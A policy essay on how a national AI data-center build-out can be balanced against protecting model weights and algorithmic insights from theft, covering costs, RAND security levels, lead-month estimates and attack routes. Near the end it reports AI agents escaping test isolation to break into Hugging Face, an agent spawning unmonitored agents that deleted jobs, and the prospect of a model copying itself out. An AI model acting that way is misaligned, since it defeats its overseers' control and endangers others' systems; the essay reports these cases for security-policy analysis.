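# Building AI data centers at home while protecting the models from theft: how a national strategy can balance the two

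## What is being built and what can be stolen

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds the specialized chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, count the current wave of construction among the largest industrial mobilizations ever attempted in peacetime. Most of it is happening in the United States, and many other governments want a share. The models trained at these sites are computer files, and anyone who copies the files and has enough chips can use a model without having paid to develop it. A government that supports the build-out (the construction of AI data centers, with their chips and power supply, in its own country) therefore has to decide how much effort should go into protecting the files and who should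 pay for it.

### Inside an AI data center

Chips and the equipment around them take up most of the budget. A single AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), and the largest sites hold hundreds of thousands of them. Fast cables and switches connect the chips so that thousands can work on one calculation. The rest of the site keeps them running, with liquid cooling, substations that step grid power down to a usable voltage, fiber-optic lines to the outside world, technicians, and guards.

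The chips are used for training and inference. Training produces a model by running through huge amounts of text and other data while a program adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, to improve the model's predictions. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or work out of it. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, occupies a very large cluster of chips for weeks or months. Inference continues for as long as people use the model. Operators can spread it over many sites, but each site needs a working copy of the weights.

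Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that a site whose computing equipment can draw one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. The model spreads the price of each item over its working life and adds the cost of capital, so each dollar of servers and network gear costs 24 cents a year and each dollar of building costs 13. Electricity costs a little under $600 million a year, about 7 percent of the total, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment running at 71 percent of capacity, and 14 percent extra for cooling and other overheads. The total depends far more on how long the chips stay useful. It is about $13 billion a year if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven. These estimates are for a typical American site on grid power with one kind of server,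 and a real project's cost could be quite different.

### The size of the build-out in late 2026

Five companies expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon plans $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's company xAI, up to $88 billion. For comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defense this fiscal year. Some of the $828 billion will go to projects other than AI data centers, and some will be spent abroad. Most of the spending by the four largest companies goes to AI, according to *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (International Business Times Australia, 2026), and those four companies' total capital spending has roughly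 tripled in two years.

Those are plans, whereas PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports money already spent, counting Oracle in place of SpaceX. The five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier and $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. It is unclear whether this pace will last. Several banks forecast $1 trillion of AI-related capital spending for 2027, but 52 percent of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months.

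*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that by May 2026 the world's AI computing power equaled that of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, an older chip that analysts use as a common unit. Epoch AI finds that new capacity is doubling every nine months. As the estimate's title suggests, the companies that train frontier models use only a minority of the total. Much of the build-out may therefore never hold weights that a foreign government would go to great lengths to steal.

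According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs records, about 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share has been rising and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research. The report puts China's share at about 18 percent by number of chips, which is higher than its share of computing power because so many of its chips are weaker models. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the European Union has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing.

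### Why governments want the sites at home

Part of the appeal is ordinary industrial policy. A large site brings construction jobs and tax revenue, unless local authorities have waived the taxes. But a finished data center employs few people relative to its cost, so employment alone would hardly explain why heads of government now give the subject so much attention.

More broadly, Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host the build-out will shape who controls AI, which values go into it and how people use it. They fear that if authoritarian states pull ahead, those states will use AI for repression at home and military dominance abroad. They also argue that the advantage of an early start compounds, because a company that gets its chips running sooner can train better models and do more research, and the better models then help to produce the next generation. One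 can measure the resulting lead by how many months a country's best models are ahead of a rival's. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want to change the position of democracies relative to their rivals, but they explicitly do not ask for a faster build-out overall.

Building data centers at home gives some countries more control over AI than others. American companies own most of the frontier models and most of the sites, so the US government has legal power over both. A smaller country that hosts chips for a foreign company gains physical jurisdiction over the building, which has some value in a crisis, but not control of the model. If the company runs frontier weights there, the country also takes on a duty to guard them.

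### Weights, insights and distillation

A rival who wants to benefit from someone else's model can try to obtain its weights, the algorithmic insights behind them, or the abilities that show in its answers.

A thief gains most by stealing a model's weights. RAND (2024), which shaped most later work on the subject, focused on weights because they combine everything that is expensive about a model: the computing, the data and the improvements in method. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids these costs, but to run the stolen weights he needs chips for inference and the model's architecture (its structural plan), which he may be able to work out from the weights. He can then use the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The developer still has the original and may not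 notice the theft for some time.

The weights of a frontier model are easier to defend because they run to terabytes. Nobody can memorize them, and a transfer of that volume is hard to hide in network traffic. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats them as a uniquely defensible asset for this reason. A developer can also keep the weights on a limited set of known servers and let most employees work with the model through software that never gives them the file. But a few terabytes still fit on a portable drive, so size protects the weights only where someone monitors both network traffic and what people carry out of the building. The weights may also be held in several kinds of places. RAND lists training, research, internal use, public service, and installations that a customer runs on its own premises, each with its own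 ways in.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the RAND sequel to the work on weights, includes methods for preparing and training a model, improving it after training, and running it efficiently. An insight can take anywhere from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code to express. Experts at RAND's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Insights can't be confined to a server room because they are spread across code, documents, slides, messages and people's memories, and many employees need them for their daily work. The most valuable insights are also not always the hardest to steal.

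Anyone with the chips to run stolen model weights can use them at once, but the value of a stolen training method depends on who has it. It is useless to a criminal gang that cannot find a buyer, while a state with its own chips, data and engineers can apply it to every model it builds afterwards. The gains can be large, since better methods alone halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But methods lose their value, some within weeks, as other researchers find the same thing or something better. The two kinds of theft also overlap, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods from them.

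Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies part of its ability without its weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. A rival can do it by opening accounts with a public AI service, asking the model many questions and collecting the answers. Physical security at the data center does not prevent this. The copy is partial, and the rival still has to pay for training. The developer can limit and monitor accounts, but it cannot withhold the answers altogether and stay in business, because they are what it sells.

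*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the roughly sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would by itself mean a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers close roughly half of that gap by distilling American models. The estimate is calculated from benchmark scores and computing power, so its accuracy depends on the assumed link between the two. If it is roughly right, Chinese developers already gain considerable capability from American models without stealing any files. This makes protecting weights somewhat less valuable, but still worthwhile, because a distilled copy is less capable than the original.

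### The five security levels

Most people in the field describe how well a developer protects its weights using the scale that RAND introduced in 2024. RAND defined each of the scale's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random |
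| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, some able to mount more than 100 such operations a year |
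| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations to which such a state gives its full resources |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also meets every SL3 requirement. The same state can appear in both the SL4 and SL5 rows, depending on how badly it wants the model and how much it will commit to getting it. RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the attackers in its row, but is more cautious about SL5, where one "could plausibly" claim that a system stops most of them. In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of a working standard, keeps RAND's definition and describes the attackers as having expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

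RAND built the scale from interviews with about thirty specialists and a list of 38 routes by which someone might reach the weights. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. A few believed that the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. No one outside the intelligence services has much evidence on how such an attack would go, so SL4 and SL5 are best read as informed targets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later drew up a parallel scale for insights, with the same five types of attacker. A company may reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights.

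### The problem

Building more data centers increases the need for security, but security can slow construction. Spending on chips should produce better models, which are worth more to thieves, and running a model at more sites means more copies of its weights to protect. Protection also takes money, engineers and time that could otherwise go toward opening the next site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $540 million, or about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. Companies probably won't strike the right balance on their own. As IAPS points out, a breach also harms national security and other firms, and a company has little reason to count those losses when it sets its security budget. A government that pushes only for construction may help pay for a model that its rival also runs. If it demands the strongest protection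 at every site, it may get fewer sites, get them later and have a smaller lead.

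## Estimate what a theft would cost the country that built the model

When a model is stolen, the country that built it loses the advantage of being the only one with a model that good. The size of that loss depends on how far ahead the model was, what the thief can do with it, and how soon a better one replaces it. The model's development cost is roughly what the thief saved. It doesn't measure the country's loss, because the developer would have spent the money anyway, still has its copy, and can still sell access to it.

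### What each side pays

A developer pays for chips and power long before it knows whether a model will turn out well. It also pays for research, much of which leads nowhere. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most of the money that AI companies spend on computing goes to experiments. The training costs that RAND cited for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are therefore only part of the cost of making those models. Across the whole industry, American private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to a Stanford study reported by Fortune (2026).

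A thief pays for the operation but not for the experiments behind the model, including the failed ones. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) lists the rough budgets RAND assigned to the attackers on its scale: up to $1 million for a criminal syndicate or a corporate spy, up to $10 million for a state's standard operation, and up to $1 billion for a leading state's top priority. The largest of these budgets equals what a one-gigawatt site costs its owner every six weeks.

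The thief then has to run the copy. At Epoch AI's figure for the United States, $8.5 million per megawatt per year, 50 megawatts of chips would cost about $425 million a year. A thief who wants to use the model across an army or an economy will probably spend more on running it than on stealing it. If he already owns the chips, he has to take them off other work.

With the weights, the thief can also train the model further on his own data and use it to teach other models without needing an account with the builder. That last use is the main concern of *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief. A rival short of chips could get around American export controls by stealing a large model and distilling it into smaller ones that need less computing. But distilled models lose some ability. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's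 R1, which uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) at a time, with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from it. The smaller model scored 93.9 percent in mathematics against R1's 97.3, but only 59.1 percent against 71.5 on graduate-level science questions. Distillation lets the thief do more with his chips, but the builder can do the same, so the ratio of computing capacity between the two sides doesn't change.

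The commercial loss is harder to estimate. A rival could sell a cheap service based on the stolen model, though a state that wanted to keep its theft secret might not. Anthropic's response to copying gives a hint of the loss. It has tightened its defenses against distillation at a cost of perhaps 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Presumably it thinks copying would cost at least that much, but it also says it worries about Chinese developers releasing similar models without safeguards, so it accepts some of that cost for safety rather than to protect its market share.

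### What the copy leaves out

A thief who has the weights still needs computing power to use them. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of that power, and that Chinese developers are held back by a shortage of advanced chips and memory. Cheap power helps those developers run less efficient chips, but it doesn't make up for the shortage of advanced ones.

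A stolen model would also fall behind as newer models came out. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth by mid-September because American developers had released better models.

The cost of a theft also depends on whether the thief gets the know-how behind the model. Lohn (2026), who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thinks such knowledge is worth more to a thief than blueprints. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, he gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Building one is hard even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience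 that teams of engineers carry in their heads. An AI model's weights contain the result of thousands of choices about data and methods but not the reasons for them, so a thief who wants to build the next model has to work out the reasons or steal them separately.

Epoch AI reckons that even a rival who learned the methods immediately would need to start a new training run, which might take three months, while the leaders moved on. But this protection may be weakening. Lohn notes that companies now write down how they work so that AI agents can do the work, which means an intruder can copy files containing experience that employees used to carry in their heads.

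### Checking the lead

American models are about six and a half months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an estimate used in a podcast episode by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did that long ago. Most other estimates are close. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing center, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model released in June 2026, was about as capable as an American model from December 2025. In hacking skills it matched an American model from February 2026, a gap of only about four months.

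Some estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are further apart. CAISI had estimated that an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI also saw the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis's index showed it holding steady. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek put the same model three to six months behind. Bloomberg Intelligence measured only a 3 percent difference in benchmark scores in October, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But benchmark scores don't measure how many months behind a model is, and nearly all models score near the top on an easy test. In CAISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one mathematics competition, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored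 99.5. On a test of building working software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2.

So six and a half months is a fair estimate of the lead in models that the public can use, but it is probably too low for the models a thief would want. Epoch AI dates each model by its public release, while American developers often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason.

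*How far behind are open models?* distinguishes a backward-looking measure of the gap, which is the age of the American model that today's best rival matches, from a forward-looking one, which is how long the rival will need to match today's best American model. Researchers can calculate only the backward measure, but the loss from a theft depends on the forward one, because a thief steals today's model. The two will differ if the pace of progress is changing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, suggests that the gap could reach nine months as the United States tightens its limits on rented chips and American developers make distillation harder.

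### Checking the computing power

The other common figure, that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, needs more correction. It comes from the Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the distillation estimate in the previous section. ChinaTalk explains that the institute compared the top American AI companies with the Chinese ones and counted the chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. 80,000 Hours applies the same number to the two countries as a whole, where the gap is smaller. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, quoted by Just Security, gives the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent, a ratio of about five to one. The shares in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) are 77 and 12 percent, a little over six to one, and Epoch AI's count of the computing power added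 since 2022 gives a ratio of about seven to one.

The right ratio depends on who runs the stolen model. If a Chinese AI company runs it, the ratio is about 16. If a government wanted the model badly enough, it could commandeer chips from the rest of the economy, and the ratio would be roughly between five and seven. The builder could do the same, but many of its chips are already used for other paid work.

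### A worked example

If a rival that is six and a half months behind copies the best American model on the day of its release and can run it immediately, the American lead in model quality falls to zero that day.

The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, measured by the time a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. A rival following the same path six and a half months behind would be at about eight hours. The theft would move the rival from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take more than three.

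After a theft, the country that built the model would still be able to run more copies of it. If American companies have 16 times the computing power of their Chinese competitors, and both sides give the model the same share of it, the Americans can run about 16 times as many copies. They can then do about 16 times as much of any work that divides easily, such as writing ordinary software or answering customers. The ratio matters much less where one good result is enough. A state trying to break into a particular power grid needs to find only one way in, and the exploit scores suggest that a stolen Mythos Preview would have been far better at finding it than the best Chinese model then available.

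From then on the builder's models keep improving while the copy stays the same. One month after the theft the copy is a month behind the frontier, and after six and a half months the rival's own models, if they keep up their usual pace, are as good as the copy. The lost lead shrinks from six and a half months to nothing over that period, and averages a little over three. Multiplying that average by six and a half months gives a total of about 21 lead-months, where a lead-month means one month of lead lost for one month. This deliberately simple calculation assumes that progress is steady and that the thief uses the model without learning anything from it that helps him build the next one.

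The extra chips also help to restore the lead. The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power would by itself give a 13-month lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. Distillation erases about half of that lead, as much as two doublings add, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

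### If the thief has more chips

A rival with more chips can run more copies of a stolen model. It can also do more to build its own models, which leaves a smaller lead for a theft to erase. The institute calculates that a rival outnumbered 16 to one in chips would be about 13 months behind without copying. At eight to one it would be about ten months behind, and at five to one about seven and a half. A theft by a rival with more chips would therefore erase fewer months of lead, but the rival would do much more with the model before it became outdated.

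China's access to chips depends heavily on US policy. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Some arrive legally and some are smuggled, but Chinese companies get the most by renting chips in other countries, chiefly Malaysia and Singapore. In one case, engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. The United States has since tightened its rules on renting. American companies now supply about 50 times as much AI computing power as Chinese manufacturers do, so if these channels closed permanently and Chinese factories did not catch up, the gap would grow far beyond 16 to one. Stolen weights would then be much less useful to China, at least for work that needs many copies of the model.

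### If models change every few months

The loss depends heavily on when the theft happens, because the copy ages. A model more than six and a half months old is worth almost nothing to a rival whose own models are already as good. An unreleased model is worth more. A rival that steals a model two months before release starts eight and a half months ahead of where it would have been, and the total loss rises from 21 lead-months to about 36.

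If a thief keeps access and can copy each new model as it appears, the country that built the models never regains its lead in quality. Over a year, it loses 78 lead-months, almost four times the loss from a single theft.

If American developers manage to stop distillation, their lead should grow towards the 13 months that their chips would give them, which would make their weights more valuable to steal. In the simple calculation, doubling the lead quadruples the loss from a theft, because the copy gives the thief a bigger advantage and stays useful for longer.

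| Situation | Lead lost on the first day | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single theft, at the smallest gap since 2023 | 4 months | 8 lead-months |
| Single theft, at the current gap | 6.5 months | 21 lead-months |
| Single theft, two months before release | 8.5 months | 36 lead-months |
| Single theft, after distillation has stopped | 13 months | 85 lead-months |
| Continued access for a year, at the current gap | 6.5 months | 78 lead-months |

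Anthropic says its new defenses have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them, so the scenario in the fourth row may never fully occur. Still, each step toward it gives a rival more reason to try to steal the weights.

### If the model can do AI research

The simple calculation fails when the stolen model can help build its successor. The thief then gains something like a large staff of researchers, so the benefit no longer fades to zero as the copy ages.

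In April 2026 Epoch AI described the research gains from AI as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. It changed sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the research.

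If the builder's pace of progress doubles and the rival's doesn't, the gap grows each calendar month by a month of progress at the old pace. A lead of six and a half months would become twelve and a half after half a year. If a stolen model let the rival double its pace too, the gap would stay at six and a half, so the builder would lose six months of lead to the theft, on top of any loss from the rival's use of the copy as a product. This is an upper bound because most of a developer's computing power goes to experiments, and a rival with a sixteenth of the chips could run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments for them to learn from.

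Dean's forecast describes an extreme case, the AI 2027 scenario, in which China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month, and the company spends most of the year raising its security to the top level. Dean expects companies to care more about security as their models get better at research, because a lead then compounds. The scenario was speculative when it was published in April 2025, but METR's findings make its central assumption more plausible.

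### What earlier espionage was worth

No one has yet measured the effect of a stolen frontier model, so the nearest evidence comes from other technologies. The most careful study is *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), by Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson. They took records of the information that informants gave East Germany's foreign intelligence service between 1970 and 1989 and matched it to industries. They then compared the amount each industry received with changes in that industry's productivity gap between West and East Germany.

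The productivity gap narrowed more in industries that received more information, even after Glitz and Meyersson accounted for other ways technology could have crossed the border. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that without the spying, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been about six percentage points wider. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality items, and industries already close to West German standards benefited more.

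Both findings apply well to AI. Few single items would be more valuable to steal than the weights of a frontier model, and Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier to use them. But East Germany spied on this scale for twenty years and still ended far behind.

The other obvious comparison is the Soviet atomic bomb, first tested in August 1949 using an American design that Soviet spies had supplied. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without that help. A congressional committee had similarly estimated in 1951 that spying saved them 18 months or more. Nobody can test these estimates of what would have happened otherwise. The stolen knowledge saved time on design but did much less to supply the uranium that the Soviet project had to wait for, much as a thief today would have to find chips.

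The Soviet case probably overstates what a rival would gain from stealing one AI model, because a bomb design keeps its value for decades and a model loses most of its value in months. The exception would be a model good enough at research to help develop later ones.

### The case that theft matters less

Some people think all of this exaggerates the loss because Chinese models are already close behind. Many of these are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* finds that the time open models take to catch up halves with each new generation. If that trend continued, a stolen model would soon have almost no value, since the thief could simply wait. At a four-month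 gap, the calculation above already gives a loss of only eight lead-months.

Lohn adds that China is competing for something different. American companies, he says, want the most capable AI they can build, whatever it costs, and hope that it will eventually improve itself. Chinese companies want their AI to be widely used, so they give away models that are good enough for most purposes and cheap to develop. These undercut American services even inside the United States. He points to how Beijing treats American technology it could have legally. China's internet controls block American AI services, and when the United States allowed sales of some advanced chips, the US commerce secretary told the Senate that China had not bought any. In April 2026 testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan likewise described China as running several races, for efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in the physical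 world.

Beijing also has reason to distrust American models. Lohn cites research showing that someone can plant a hidden trigger in a model with just 250 documents, and leaked Anthropic code that included a routine for poisoning the models of anyone trying to copy the company's product. Because Beijing worries about what is inside a model, it might hesitate to run a stolen one in its army or ministries. It could still run the copy on an isolated network or use it only to generate training data, but the copy would then be worth less.

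Lohn still considers theft a concern. He told the commission that China's motives to steal AI had been limited until recently but were growing, mainly because the best models now give a tactical advantage in cyberattacks. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public, so China could learn its capabilities only by stealing it. The companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found. Lohn wants Congress to ask for assurances that developers can protect their technology before it gives them public support.

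The argument from closeness also has a weakness, since Chinese models are close partly because their developers copy American ones. Anthropic attributes China's position to distillation and loopholes in export controls. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the researchers' estimates are consistent with its claim. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, the Hindustan Times reports. Today's gap between Chinese and American models therefore doesn't show how large the loss from a theft would be once distillation, the easier kind of copying, stops.

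Others doubt that copying ever helps a rival overtake. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* argues that the Soviet chip industry stayed permanently a step behind because officials ordered engineers to copy American chips exactly. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models for much the same reason. This is a good argument about long-run leadership and may be right for ordinary products, but it is weaker for a model that does research, because a rival that catches up can then use the same tool as the leader. Epoch AI notes that catching up makes it easier to pull ahead later.

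CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* argues that Beijing will reach advanced AI anyway, probably within a few years, so the United States should spend its effort on rules that apply to everyone. Even if that is right, a theft would bring the date forward. 80,000 Hours expects Chinese models to raise the same concerns as today's most powerful American model about six months later. Software companies can use those months to fix the flaws that such a model would find, and a theft would take away most of that time.

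## Judge how exposed the models are

How urgent it is to prevent a theft that would erase 21 lead-months depends on how soon it could happen and how many attackers could carry it out. No one can measure the chance of theft directly, so a government has to infer it from the ways into the developers' systems, the attackers that current defenses would stop, and the known thefts.

### The routes to a model

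RAND's 2024 list contains 38 attack routes. RAND included a route if it found evidence that attackers had already used it against some digital system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for real cases that had never become public. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. Defenders can use the list to decide which routes to consider, but not to estimate the odds of an attack. RAND's scores for how easily each kind of attacker could use each route are rounded averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes.

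RAND sorted the 38 routes into nine categories, according to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*. Several cover software intrusion, such as running unauthorized code on the developer's computers or signing in with an employee's stolen credentials. Others involve bribing people, entering buildings, or going through suppliers whose equipment or code ends up in the data center. Another covers attacks that work only on AI systems.

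IAPS consulted 21 specialists in cyber and hardware security to find routes of attack that defenders neglect. One route uses the electromagnetic emissions and changes in power draw that chips produce as they work. An attacker who measures these can sometimes infer a secret such as an encryption key. IAPS thinks today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against this, but independent researchers find it hard to check because manufacturers keep the designs secret.

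Attackers can also tamper with cables, cooling, power systems and other equipment before installation. IAPS considers parts made in China especially risky, though parts from elsewhere may be vulnerable too. A data center contains products from many vendors, and IAPS gives priority to weaknesses like this one, where no single company is responsible for the defense. A government can probably help more here than in areas that a developer's own security team already watches.

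The last neglected step is getting the weights out. An intruder who has reached the files still has to move terabytes of data over the site's main network, the separate network that technicians use to manage the equipment, or a hidden channel. An outbound limit, which caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, slows this step. Copying a two-terabyte model would take less than half an hour at 10 gigabits per second but about six months at one megabit per second, and by then the copy would have lost most of its value. A cap that low would be too slow for a busy public service, so it suits training sites better. It also has to cover every connection, and it doesn't stop anyone from carrying a drive out of the building.

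Developers now also have to think about their own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR described in an investigation the following month. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes a smaller incident at Anthropic. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and it started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes this was an accident but has no record that would confirm it. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the problem.

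No outsider was involved in either case, but an outsider who took control of such an agent would have gained its access. A future model might also try to copy itself out of the building. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably prevent that.

Distillation requires no break-in. RAND has a separate list of 44 routes for stealing algorithmic insights, which it considers harder to protect than weights.

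### Which attackers the defenses would stop

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, who said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

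According to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, the ratings come from two people the newspaper did not name, and Reuters could not confirm the ratings. They cover two companies and leave out other developers of frontier models, such as Google and SpaceX. A single rating for a whole company also hides differences in security between sites. The same weights may be stored on a well-guarded training cluster and on a rented server that answers customers' questions, and a thief will choose the easier target.

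Anthropic makes a similar admission in an appendix on weight security in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designs its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and state hackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and adds that no frontier developer can yet stop them. Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, which is on its own scale and differs from RAND's SL3. The two overlap a great deal, but RAND expects a system at SL3 to stop disgruntled employees, so a company that excludes the more sophisticated insiders could reasonably rate slightly below SL3.

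The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outbound data, a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights, a list of the only programs that may run, and hourly re-authentication for staff with special privileges. These are real obstacles, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not identify the six, so outsiders can't tell which controls have known weaknesses. Anthropic has good reason not to publish a list of its weak points, but a government with security clearances and legal powers could ask to see one.

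Anthropic may also be keeping its most valuable model behind the same protections. The risk report revealed Model 2, which Anthropic calls somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intends to use only internally. Theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, according to thezvi, who objects that Anthropic still treats state attackers as outside the scope of its security.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment. It called this a matter of national security that requires industry and government to work together. OpenAI told the newspaper that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed its rating in the answers that ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports.

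It is safer to assume that the developers' defenses would stop most criminals, but that a leading state would have a good chance of stealing the weights if it made that a priority. The ratings don't mean that China could take the weights whenever it liked. A few of RAND's specialists thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, though the developers don't claim that.

### What people have taken so far

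Linwei Ding's case is the clearest example of an insider stealing AI technology for the benefit of China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, starting in May 2022, he copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one machine. At the same time, he was setting up his own AI company in China.

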